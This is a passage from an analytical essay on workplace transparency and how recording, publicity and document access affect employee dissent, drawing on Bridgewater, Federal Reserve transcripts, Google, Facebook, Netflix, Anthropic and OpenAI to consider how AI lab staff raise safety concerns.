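In January 2016 Christopher Tarui, a Bridgewater employee, filed a complaint with a Connecticut human rights agency, alleging that his supervisor had sexually harassed him. He called the firm a "cauldron of fear and intimidation" and, according to Levy's *The Bridgewater employee who filed a sexual harassment claim has left*, said this atmosphere had kept him silent about the harassment. Dalio replied that Bridgewater was exactly the opposite, that many employees had used its confidential channels, and that management had handled the case lawfully.

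*Sexual Harassment Suit Calls World's Largest Hedge Fund a "Cauldron of Fear"* (Shen, 2016) reports that Tarui and the firm withdrew the state complaint in March 2016 without a clear explanation. Tarui dropped his claim in August and took a job at another firm. A company spokesman said he received no money. No court or agency ruled on whether his account was true. His allegation still illustrates a real danger, that people in a heavily recorded workplace may doubt that even the private channels are private.

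The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, brought a related case in June 2016. It alleged that Bridgewater had suspended Tarui because he threatened to file charges, and that the firm's standard contract interfered with employees' rights. Bridgewater denied the allegations. Akin Gump's *The NLRB's Complaint Against Bridgewater and What It Means for Investment Managers* (2016) describes the disputed terms, which required employees to keep "any non-public information" about the firm's affairs confidential, including pay and how the firm organised its departments. Employees could not give such information to the media or disparage the firm or its people, and they had to take disputes to individual arbitration.

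After the parties settled, the NLRB withdrew its complaint in October 2016 without a trial or ruling, as Pullman & Comley's *The NLRB's Challenge To Bridgewater's Confidentiality Clauses* explains. Outten & Golden's *Bridgewater Settlement Spotlights Employers' Heavy Handed Use of Employment Contract Provisions* (2017) adds that Tarui received no damages but Bridgewater released him from his non-compete obligations.

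Akin Gump, a law firm writing for investment managers, called these terms "garden variety" for the industry, so radical transparency probably did not cause them. But the terms make Bridgewater harder to study. The New York Times found only seven former employees willing to talk about the firm, none on the record, and cited the confidentiality agreements as a reason.

Bridgewater also restricted some information internally. In *Keep exceptions to radical transparency very rare*, Dalio lists staff pay, legal disputes and the firm's investment logic as examples of what it might withhold. After leaks to the press, he limited some highly sensitive material to nearly a hundred trusted people and released it to others later. This is still more open than most companies. Dalio also promised to tell staff when he was withholding something and why.

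The restriction on investment logic matters most for the comparison with AI labs. In 2020, when a new committee took over investment decisions, Bridgewater let more senior people see its entire trading model. This helped them spot what was missing and made improvements faster and easier, according to a 2024 article in FA Magazine. Before that, many employees could watch a colleague's mistakes on video but couldn't fully examine the model that invested the clients' money. An AI lab that copied the earlier arrangement would record an engineer's objection but keep the test results secret.

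### "The Fund" and its critics

Copeland's book opens in 2009, with Dalio questioning Katina Stefanova, a senior manager who had fallen behind on hiring, in front of about ten people, most of whom outranked her. According to Copeland, he repeatedly called her stupid until she ran from the room in tears. Dalio then had the recording edited to make himself look kinder, sent it to the whole staff and had it played to job candidates. Candidates who were too quick to sympathise with her scored poorly.

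Stefanova reminded Dalio that he had known about the slow hiring all along, and he answered that if he had approved it, she was at fault for not telling him he was wrong. Used this way, a duty to speak up lets a boss blame subordinates for his own decisions. Copeland also writes that few of the senior people in the room came to her defence. Any who thought the treatment unfair but stayed silent broke the firm's central rule in a recorded meeting.

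In *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, Dalio called the book a "sensational and inaccurate" tabloid work by a rejected job applicant who had relied on dismissed employees. Bridgewater called the book's overall narrative "ridiculous". In *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, Mathews (2023) reported Dalio's claim that a fact checker had found more than 400 invented points. Mathews noted that Dalio did not mention the book's extensive on-the-record sourcing, which included some of the firm's most senior people.

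Readers should be cautious about the dialogue and motives in Copeland's scenes. The video itself is better documented, because former employees had described it to The New York Times seven years earlier and said the firm no longer showed it. Dalio's complaint about dismissed employees is partly fair, since they may hold grudges. But if a company punished dissenters, many of them would be among those it dismissed, so ignoring dismissed employees would exclude the most important witnesses.

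### Whether criticism flowed upward

Dalio gave up control in September 2022. Nir Bar Dea, who joined in 2015 and became sole chief executive in 2023, has since given an account of the earlier culture that is hard to reconcile with the Haskel email. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that Today in the Markets reposted as *Bridgewater's chief says he has 'rewired' world's largest hedge fund*, that feedback went "almost entirely" from the top down when he arrived. He said most feedback now goes from junior employees to senior ones.

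Bar Dea had a motive to exaggerate the change, as he was trying to distinguish himself from the founder. But he has also defended the firm, calling Copeland's book "ridiculously inaccurate" in an email to staff, so his description of the past deserves more weight than a disgruntled former employee's. Former employees told Bloomberg much the same thing in 2017, that everyone had to bend to Dalio's way. Dalio's believability score was among the highest in the company, although the firm said other believable people could overrule him. Senior staff could probably criticise junior staff far more easily than junior staff could criticise them. Bridgewater could test this by checking how many of its 3 million dots junior staff gave to senior staff, and how harsh they were.

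The new leaders kept the duty to speak up but abolished the baseball cards. It is less clear whether they kept live ratings. Mark Bertolini, co-chief executive until 2023, told The Profile in *Bridgewater Co-CEO Mark Bertolini on the Value of 'Radical Transparency'* that "You get scored every time you open your mouth". Fortune could not confirm in 2024 that the system was still in use. Bridgewater says in its current statement of philosophy that feedback from less powerful people is the most important kind and the hardest to get. It warns that some may hold back for fear of a backlash and makes managers responsible for noticing.

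Paul Ross and Jeff Gardner, two veterans whom the firm dismissed in 2023, allege that they faced such a backlash. In a court petition, they said that they complained to senior management about poor investment performance, met a "strong negative reaction", and lost their jobs partly in retaliation. Gardner also questioned whether the firm had fairly disclosed trading costs to clients. Bridgewater answered that Ross lacked investing experience and cost too much, and that Gardner had turned down several other positions. Ross had separately complained formally of favouritism and discrimination over the promotions in the same shake-up, and an outside law firm found no merit in his complaint. Burton reports that other employees were uneasy about how those promotions looked, but raised it privately with colleagues.

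## What people say when others can watch

The Bridgewater employees who felt uneasy about the 2023 promotions confided in colleagues, and nobody can know what they would have said in a meeting without cameras. Records from the US Federal Reserve allow a similar comparison of how the same people talked with and without an outside audience. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually read everything they said in meetings, and transcripts survive from before and after.

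### The Federal Reserve's accidental experiment

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates at eight meetings a year. It has 19 members when full: seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, five of whom vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish those of future meetings too, with a five-year delay.

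*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts that Greenspan warned Congress against publishing a record of the committee's meetings. He argued that members needed to try out half-formed ideas on one another, and that a public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The episode is a good test of how exposure affects speech because the members did not choose the change and few of them saw it coming. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. They compared the incentives to disagree in public and in private for people with "career concerns", whose prospects depend on how able outsiders think they are. They then examined 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change. An earlier version,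 *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), found the effect in opinions on both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

Spoken disagreement is a better measure here than votes, because committee members often argue and then vote with the group. Meade (2005), who compiled the data, noted a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private conference votes.

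*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives simple counts from Meade's data. It compares 32 meetings on either side of 1993, leaving out that year and counting only voting members.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who voiced dissent | 17 | 5 |
| Presidents who voiced dissent | 31 | 22 |
| Governors who voted against | 16 | 2 |
| Presidents who voted against | 19 | 11 |

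Each figure counts occasions, so one person can appear several times. Altogether, voiced dissents fell from 48 (about 15% of the opinions that voting members gave) to 27 (about 8%).

Swank and colleagues found no sign that members disagreed less because the later decisions were easier. The committee changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and it departed more often from the bias it had previously announced. Still, a before-and-after comparison of one committee can't rule out every other cause, and Greenspan may have become more dominant over these years, particularly among the governors.

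### Where the arguments went

Voiced dissent fell by 71% among governors but by only 29% among presidents. One likely reason is that the governors could disagree elsewhere. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead members to talk one-on-one in private, then announce positions they had already settled at the public meetings.

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described something similar. Greenspan at first visited the governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. He then replaced these visits with a discussion at the governors' own Monday meeting, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer called this discussion a "much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting the next day.

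According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast only 4 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. His figures imply that they cast more than half of the dissents from 1957 to 1993. He attributes the decline to members negotiating potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

Swank and colleagues explain why a committee might do this. Capable experts tend to reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement makes everyone look less capable. If outsiders can read the debate, members have a reason to argue privately beforehand and then present a united front. This recreates the old secrecy if everyone attends the earlier meeting, but if some members are missing, the others may settle the decision with less information.

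If a lab films its launch meetings, the head of the lab and the heads of testing and product could have the real argument on a call the night before. An engineer who thinks three days of testing was too short would probably not be on that call. Colleagues who watched the recording would see no one object and might wrongly conclude that no one had doubts.

But this also means the counts overstate how much dissent the Fed lost. Some of the governors' objections presumably still reached Greenspan, but earlier and in private. If the aim is for a concern to reach someone who can act on it, a private warning to the chairman succeeds even though it isn't in the transcript.

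### Better preparation and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues used software to measure how members talked and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, while Greenspan, the chairman, said little. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

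In the policy discussion after the change, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, the use of numbers rose by 53%. Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches. However, the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993. If the editors removed short interjections, the decline in statements would look larger than it was.

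The researchers therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Someone with a short record has more reputation to gain or lose, so publicity should affect newcomers most. Anything that affected all members equally, such as the state of the economy, would not change the difference between the two groups. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had similarly observed that a young, career-minded regional president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

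Hansen and colleagues expressed their results as the difference between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did, by 48% of the earlier average, and covered a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, newcomers cut their statements and questions more than veterans did, by 34% and 52% of the earlier averages, and kept to a narrower range of topics. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, these patterns mostly disappeared, which suggests they were not part of an older trend.

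The evidence that newcomers also agreed more with Greenspan is weaker. The researchers used the topics each member talked about to estimate that member's chance of dissenting. By this measure, newcomers became 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, while the average for all members hardly moved. When the researchers used the hand-coded record of disagreements instead, the gap between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is much stronger than the evidence that they hid contrary opinions. Taking less part in debate could be harmful by itself at a lab, where a safety concern may begin as a question about why the tests took only three days.

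Newcomers did gain influence. The topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But their measure of influence only tracks topics, so Greenspan might have returned to a newcomer's topic to reject the newcomer's view of it.

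An engineer who expects an audience has good reason to check the test logs before the meeting, but also to avoid interrupting during it. A lab might get much of the same careful preparation, and discourage fewer interruptions, by asking for signed written evidence in advance and leaving the discussion unrecorded.

### Two warnings that nobody hears

Even a brave and honest engineer can have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, then runs a test that flags 70% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 140 of the 200 unsafe ones and 240 of the 800 safe ones. If it flags the engineer's model, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 140 out of 380, or 37%.

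An engineer who now declares the model unsafe will probably be wrong. If the declaration is recorded and colleagues keep track of who turns out to be right, silence is the safer choice. Suppose a second engineer has run an independent test of the same quality and also got a warning. Both tests would flag 98 of the 200 unsafe models and 72 of the 800 safe ones, so a model flagged by both has a 58% chance (98 out of 170) of being unsafe. Together, the engineers have enough evidence to conclude that the model is probably unsafe, but neither knows it, because each is keeping quiet about a warning that looks unconvincing on its own.

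The lab would often want to hear about even a single warning. If launching an unsafe model is three times as bad as delaying a safe one, the lab should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 25%, and one warning raises it above that. Scoring people on accuracy causes the problem because it treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. The engineers could partly avoid this by reporting the test result without declaring the model unsafe, because "my test gave a warning" remains true even if the model turns out to be harmless.

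In a 2018 laboratory experiment, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes tested how well committees combine private information. They treat strategic communication as central to how publicity affects committees that talk before voting. Participants who wanted to look competent received clues of varying reliability, discussed them and then voted. Publicity made them worse at combining their clues, both in discussion and in voting, although they were more honest than the theory had predicted. A laboratory experiment can establish cause more cleanly than the Fed's history, but these participants had much less at stake than a researcher with a career and equity to protect.

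### Showing results and showing opinions

Andrea Prat, one of the economists behind the transcript study, had earlier distinguished in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) between seeing the consequences of an expert's action and seeing the action itself. Seeing the consequences helps the employer, but experts whose actions are watched may ignore what they know and do what people expect of a capable expert.

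In a lab version of one of his numerical examples, half of all models are unsafe and half of all testers are good. Good testers always recognise an unsafe model, but their evidence on a safe one is no better than a coin toss. Bad testers' evidence is always a coin toss. A tester who finds a danger therefore has a 60% chance of being good, compared with 33% for one who finds nothing.

If the boss learns only whether each tester's verdict was right, testers do best by following their evidence, and they are right 62.5% of the time. If the boss also sees the verdicts, a tester who found nothing has a reason to report a danger anyway, because good testers tend to find dangers. The verdicts then become uninformative, testers are right only half the time, and the boss can no longer tell good testers from bad ones.

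In this version, being watched leads to too many warnings. People who are being watched lean towards whichever opinion makes them look capable. The engineer would have a reason to stay quiet about the three-day tests at a lab whose most admired researchers are known for launching products quickly, but might exaggerate at a lab that admires people who find dangerous flaws. Prat also assumes that one expert's evidence can justify a decision on its own, which the single warning in the earlier example could not.

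Prat found that revealing experts' actions is safer when the consequences are easier to see, because experts who fear being proved wrong are less likely to fake an opinion. This is a serious problem for safety dissent, since the consequences of a lab's decisions can be hard to see. A central banker can watch what happens to inflation after a decision, but a lab that delays a launch may never learn whether the model would have hurt anyone. If it launches an unsafe model, the harm may take months to appear.

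Delaying disclosure could help. Prat notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, for example, releases working papers once the government has carried out the decision. A lab could keep a launch debate private until people had used the model for a while. Staff would still know that colleagues would eventually read their words, but by then there would be some evidence of who had been right.

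### Whether less dissent means worse decisions

Some dissent is just bias, and an organisation may be better off without it. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examined 5,570 policy recommendations from 347 FOMC meetings between 1970 and 2008. It also found that disagreement with the chair fell after the change, by about ten percentage points for the average governor, from 29%, and by about four points for the average president.

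They then used a statistical model of members' information, policy preferences and concern for reputation to estimate how often members recommended the right policy, defined as lower rates in a recession or higher rates in a boom. The researchers estimate that publicity improved the recommendations overall. Members who habitually favoured low or high rates suppressed that preference to look competent and impartial, and this benefit outweighed the distortions that publicity caused.

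This is the best evidence that losing an objection is not always harmful. A lab may have one researcher who opposes every launch and another who approves every launch, and an audience could make both more careful. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it averages over different conditions. Publicity improved recommendations in recessions but made them worse in booms. Iaryczower and colleagues judge it beneficial overall for someone who minds both kinds of error equally. A lab should not weigh them equally, because launching a dangerous AI model can be far worse than delaying a safe one. With an audience, its staff could become more accurate on average but miss more dangers.

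Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, provides a second test. Until June 2007, its minutes used phrases such as "one member considered". From then on they named the speaker, and the bank published them about ten days after each meeting. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) found that members then put more effort into explaining their views and interacted less with one another. The researchers tried to separate this effect from that of the bank's forecasts of its own interest rate, which it had begun publishing a few months earlier and which could also have changed the discussions.

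Members also referred more often to their own previous views. Consistency makes people easier to understand, but it could also make a change of mind harder to admit. An engineer who was filmed approving the three-day tests in March may be slow to question them in April.

Apel and colleagues stress that the effect of publicity depends on the type of committee. Members of the Riksbank's committee expect to disagree and vote for their own positions, whereas Greenspan's committee aimed for consensus. Customs can also change while publication rules stay the same. In September 2024 a Fed governor dissented, the first to do so since 2005, and in 2025 governors dissented more than they had since the late 1990s.

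### When the boss is in the audience

The Fed's new audience was the public, but at a lab the people watching would usually include managers, who can reward or punish the speaker directly. Bernstein, who reviewed the research on workplace observation, studied this kind of audience in a field experiment at a huge mobile-phone factory in China, published in 2012. He put curtains around some production lines so that managers could no longer watch the workers, but the workers could still see one another. Output on the curtained lines rose by roughly 10 to 15%.

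Part of the reason was that workers knew faster ways of doing the job but went back to the official method when a manager was near, partly to avoid having to explain themselves. Bernstein learned this from students he had placed among the workers. The arrangement fits Prat's theory well because the curtains hid the workers' actions but still let managers see the results by counting finished phones.

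The experiment measured output, not whether anyone raised a concern, so it is weaker evidence about dissent. Curtains would also hide a dangerous shortcut as effectively as a clever one. At a lab, private discussion within the testing team may help members admit doubts, but it can also let the team agree to skip a test without anyone else knowing.

Research on how managers receive suggestions is closer to the engineer's problem. Isaakyan and colleagues reported in 2021 that managers were less willing to endorse an idea when an employee raised it in front of others than in private. Public suggestions threatened managers' image and made them defensive. The effect was weaker when the manager and employee had a good relationship.

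This casts doubt on the earlier worked example's assumption that speaking in a meeting visible to all staff raises the chance of being heard from 0.30 to 0.35. If the manager's defensiveness lowered it to 0.25 and the other numbers stayed the same, the value of speaking in that meeting would fall from −0.5 to −1.5. The effect depends heavily on who makes the decision, because the manager who chose the three-day schedule has an image to protect, while a head of the lab who had no part in choosing it may be glad to hear the objection.

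### When an audience helps the dissenter

An audience can also protect dissenters, because witnesses make it harder for a manager to punish them quietly. Some witnesses may also be allies, since most of the silent employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had coworkers who were equally uneasy about raising the same problem.

The two-warnings example shows how a dissenter can gain an ally. If the first engineer tells the meeting about a warning, a second engineer who has privately seen another one raises their estimate of the chance of danger from 37% to 58%. Because danger now seems more likely than not, even an engineer who cares only about being right does better to speak up. Telling only the manager would not have this effect unless the manager passed the information on.

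The same process can work in reverse. If the first engineer reports a clean test, the second engineer's warning only returns the chance of danger to 20%, so the second engineer has even less reason to speak. The order of speakers therefore matters a great deal. Hansen and colleagues found signs of conformity in the policy discussion, where Greenspan spoke first. A lab could reduce the problem by collecting everyone's test results in writing before anyone, especially the most senior person, gives an opinion.

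An audience may also encourage people to speak up for the group they represent. Iaryczower and colleagues found that regional presidents' recommendations tracked unemployment in their own districts more closely once the public could read the debates. Presidents whose regions had low unemployment disagreed with the chair more often. A safety researcher whose reputation depends on other safety researchers might object more firmly when those peers are watching. An audience would help most if it included many safety researchers, and much less if it were full of colleagues whose bonuses depend on the launch.

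### How far the findings carry over to labs

Central bankers, like senior lab researchers, are experts who interpret incomplete evidence, care about their professional reputations and make decisions with large consequences for other people. But a full term as a Fed governor lasts 14 years, and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms. A lab engineer whose manager can block a promotion, and who may lose unvested equity by leaving, has more to fear from an unpopular remark. For that reason, exposure could discourage dissent more at a lab than it did at the Fed.

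Committee members also have to give a view of the economy and of the proposed policy, so publicity can make them milder or briefer but rarely silent. Most people in a lab meeting can say nothing without anyone noticing. The Fed studies therefore can't measure what would worry a lab most, which is people keeping their concerns to themselves.

On the other hand, FOMC members had always spoken in front of their colleagues, and publication added outsiders to the audience. A lab that films its meetings for its own staff adds colleagues from other teams, who may be more sympathetic than politicians or the financial press. The Fed is therefore a better guide to how employees would speak if they expected recordings to leak or to appear in court.

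The delay before publication also matters. Fed members changed how they talked even though the Fed waited five years to publish a transcript, long enough for some speakers to have retired. Apel and colleagues argue that the Riksbank's ten-day delay gave its members considerably stronger incentives to do the same. AI transcription software can produce a searchable record within minutes of a lab meeting, while the launch is still undecided and the engineer still reports to the same manager.

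## How much staff are allowed to see

Much safety dissent depends on open access. An engineer who never finds out that the tests took three days can't object, whether or not the lab films its meetings. The testing team would still know about the schedule, but its members either chose it or report to the person who did.

Staff with partial access can also draw false conclusions from what they see. Suppose the engineer can see from the testing team's calendar that the tests were short, but can't see the memo explaining that the team had already run the longest tests on a nearly identical earlier model. The engineer may raise a false alarm, or mention the short tests to colleagues, who pass on a story that the lab skipped its safety checks.

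Such rumours are harder to correct when staff distrust the company, because a denial without evidence mostly persuades people who already trust it. In 2019 some Google employees suspected that the company had built new internal software to monitor them and hinder large gatherings. Google denied it, according to a Washington Post story carried by NDTV.

### Google, from open documents to "need to know"

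For most of its first two decades, Google let staff read nearly all its internal documents. These included design documents, candid project evaluations, brainstorming notes and strategic plans, but not sensitive user data, according to *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019). Google borrowed the idea from open-source software, whose developers publish their code so that anyone can improve it. Google wanted better engineering, but the policy also let employees discover projects that worried them.

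One of these was Project Maven, a contract to develop AI for US military drones. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and in June executives gave in to the criticism and dropped the contract, according to Business Insider. Activists had searched Google's systems for evidence of controversial projects and circulated what they found, a practice some of them called "internal journalism". Gallagher and Bergen describe these searches as integral to the campaign.

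Executives were far more secretive about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 300 of Google's 88,000 employees worked on it, according to Ryan Gallagher of The Intercept. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that executives kept privacy and security staff out of meetings, discouraged written notes and threatened to fire people who spoke out. Business Insider adds that executives isolated the project's teams from one another because they feared opposition from employees.

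Compartmentalisation on this scale excluded the people whose job was to object. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who worked on Dragonfly, told The Intercept (2018) that Google's head of China operations did not think the security, privacy and legal teams should be able to question his product decisions. Google held one of the first group meetings about Dragonfly in February 2017, but most employees learned of the project from press reports in August 2018.

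Staff then began to piece the project together. An engineer asked to work on it wrote a memo explaining that the system would make users log in, track their location and share the results with a Chinese partner. The Intercept (2018) reports that protesting employees passed the memo around and that Google's leaders were furious when they found out. Members of the privacy team also discovered that Dragonfly's developers had been using data from a Beijing-based website to build blacklists, and complained that the company had hidden this from them. Google shut the data system down, which "effectively ended" the project, according to *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program after ongoing pressure from employees* (Gallagher, 2018).

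Secrecy seems to have delayed most of the objections to Dragonfly without preventing a leak. It is less clear that openness led to internal dissent over Maven and secrecy led to leaks over Dragonfly, since these are only two projects and news of Maven reached the press too. The privacy team complained when Google was already under heavy public pressure, so its complaint might have achieved less a year earlier.

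Google responded to the protests and leaks by restricting access further. It updated its data policy in October 2018, and the following May its top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned all staff that opening "need to know" documents without permission could get them fired. Such documents were not necessarily labelled, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*. By then Google had stopped keeping permanent recordings of its weekly all-staff meeting for employees, and executives no longer took live questions there. In November 2019 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the meeting monthly and narrowed its scope, complaining of a "coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company".

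That month Google also fired four engineers, accusing them of systematically searching for and sharing material outside the scope of their jobs. The engineers had campaigned against Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection, and they denied breaking the rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, told reporters she had begun by typing the initials of the agency and of Google's cloud service into a search page open to all staff. Google also said that one of the four had tracked a colleague's calendar without permission, which would be harder to defend as a search for evidence.

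Other employees told Gallagher and Bergen that they were now afraid to click on documents from other teams. Google called the fear unfounded, and Walker wrote that opening a restricted document by accident was not a firing offence. Some programmers protested by building a tool that let colleagues automatically email Walker every time they opened a document.

This fear affects dissent earlier than the fear of speaking up does. In the formula from the earlier worked example, an engineer risked retaliation only by raising a concern. If reading is risky too, the engineer may avoid the testing team's results and never find a concern to raise. A vague rule makes this worse because careful people will also avoid documents they are allowed to read.

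Google had reasons for the change besides suppressing protest. Walker argued that a company of more than 100,000 people could not give everyone the full context of every decision. Cloud customers expected discretion, and some employees were tired of what one called "a new cycle of outrage every few days". A spokeswoman said Google was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns. That may have been true of its formal rules, but employees are less able to raise concerns about projects they can't see. One employee told BuzzFeed News that organising against Maven would have been "much more difficult" under the new policy.

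Being as frank about hard decisions as Amodei might have helped Google here. Edmondson, whose hospital research linked open discussion to error reporting, said a company has to explain a change like this. Walker had instead claimed the policy had always existed, which offended long-serving employees who remembered otherwise.

Google staff protested again in February 2026, when more than 100 of them wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to request limits on the US military's use of Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). A public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already drawn attention to the issue, so the signatories could learn about it without internal documents, which an engineer worried about a flaw in an unreleased model would need.

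### Facebook and Netflix

Facebook went through a similar cycle in 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network and gave them to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal. They included research by Facebook staff on how Instagram could harm teenagers. Haugen could read much of this material because Facebook let employees browse discussions well outside their own teams. That October, the company told staff it would make some internal groups on platform safety and elections private, citing leaks.

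Many of Facebook's researchers had written down their concerns where colleagues could read them, and Haugen's main allegation was that executives knew about the harms and did too little. Facebook disputed this and said the published documents gave a misleading picture of its work. If Haugen was right, open access led many researchers to speak up, but the company failed to act on what they said. Making the safety groups private would do nothing about that failure, and it would hide the discussion from colleagues who might support a warning or correct it.

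Netflix had also shared unusually sensitive business information with its staff. In October 2021 Bloomberg published internal figures on the cost and performance of a Dave Chappelle comedy special that some employees considered harmful to transgender people. Netflix dismissed an employee it accused of sharing confidential information. The employee, who was helping to organise a staff walkout over the special, denied leaking the information.

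The dispute was about a comedy programme, so it is only indirectly relevant to safety, but it illustrates a different response to a leak, which is to dismiss the person responsible and let everyone else keep their access. That seems better for dissent than closing the documents to staff, but the company has to identify the right person. If it dismisses an organiser who says they are innocent, colleagues may well conclude that the real offence was organising.

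### Anthropic's notebooks and the March leak

Anthropic appears to give its staff unusually broad access for a frontier AI company. Each employee has a personal Slack channel, called a notebook, for posting thoughts and work in progress that colleagues can read. The company's head of growth said on a podcast that people could learn whatever they wanted by entering these channels, including the research organisation's, and that he encouraged staff to "argue with Dario". According to Digital Today, which relays Business Insider's account of the interview, an employee who disagreed with something Amodei had said at an all-staff meeting immediately criticised it in Amodei's own notebook, which started a debate.

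The story is encouraging, but an executive chose to tell it. The criticism was also about the boss's conduct in one meeting, as it was in Haskel's email to Dalio. Asking Amodei to postpone a launch would be a harder test.

The notebooks also give staff open access while exposing what they say. Founded describes Amodei's long Slack posts, and the equally long replies they attract, as a running archive of the company's internal debates. An engineer can read it to find out why the company made a decision. But a half-formed worry the engineer posts there will stay under their name, so new employees in particular may prefer to read without posting.

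In early March 2026 someone leaked one of Amodei's posts to The Information, a technology news site. In the post, written during a dispute over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models, he attacked OpenAI and President Trump. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post jeopardized negotiations with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it encouraged the administration to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

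The leak probably did some damage, though how much is unclear. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had written the post within hours of the defence secretary publicly announcing the designation. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, the day the post leaked. Because the designation had already been announced, the leak can at most have made the government less willing to back down. Amodei apologised for the tone and said that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

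Albergotti argued that Amodei's openness dated from when Anthropic was a small research group, and that the memo was bound to leak from a company so large and closely watched. If Amodei responds by writing more cautiously, staff will learn less about his reasoning and have less to argue with. In early April, after the leak, the head of growth was still describing the notebooks as open.

Rapid growth may be a greater strain. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026, when Amodei said he could be frank because the company tried to hire people it trusted. By November it had roughly 5,300, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). It is hard to vouch for that many new colleagues in nine months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that former employees and others familiar with the company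 said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Nothing made public by early December shows that the listing changed what its staff could read. The new restrictions reporters described applied to the bankers who handled the sale. Anthropic limited some banks to teams of four, and *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company watermarked each copy of its filings and logged which pages people opened.

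The listing gives Anthropic a new reason to restrict access. Employees can't legally trade shares while they hold important information that the public lacks, so a listed company must either limit who sees such information or limit when staff can sell. Netflix shared sensitive figures widely while it was listed, so openness is possible. But Anthropic's employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity at the listing, an average of about $44 million each, so those who want to sell have a personal reason to prefer knowing less.

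### Clearance by project at OpenAI

OpenAI has moved towards compartmentalisation. The Decoder recounts a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees could access only the projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". As early as 2024, while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person familiar with the rules complained, "You either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI has since refined them.

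An engineer on a chat product might never see the test schedule for a model whose project they aren't cleared for. The people on that project would see it, but they may have spent a year on the model and be eager to launch it. They would also find it harder to get a second opinion. Someone who suspects that the model could help design a dangerous virus might normally ask a biologist on another team, but if the biologist lacks clearance, asking could break the rules.

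Tents also separate people who have complementary evidence. If the two engineers in the earlier example, whose warnings were convincing only together, worked in different tents, they could not combine those warnings even if both were willing to speak. OpenAI's commitment to let employees request summaries of test results could help, but only if they know which results to ask for.

Reporters have written less about what staff can see at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the need-to-know policy presumably applies there, but it is unclear how strictly. Meta, formerly Facebook, has continued to fight leaks and fired about 20 employees over them in early 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told employees at his car company Tesla in 2018 that communication should take the shortest path instead of following the chain of command. He was advising Tesla's staff on whom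 to talk to, which is weak evidence of which documents xAI's staff can open.

### The security case for limits

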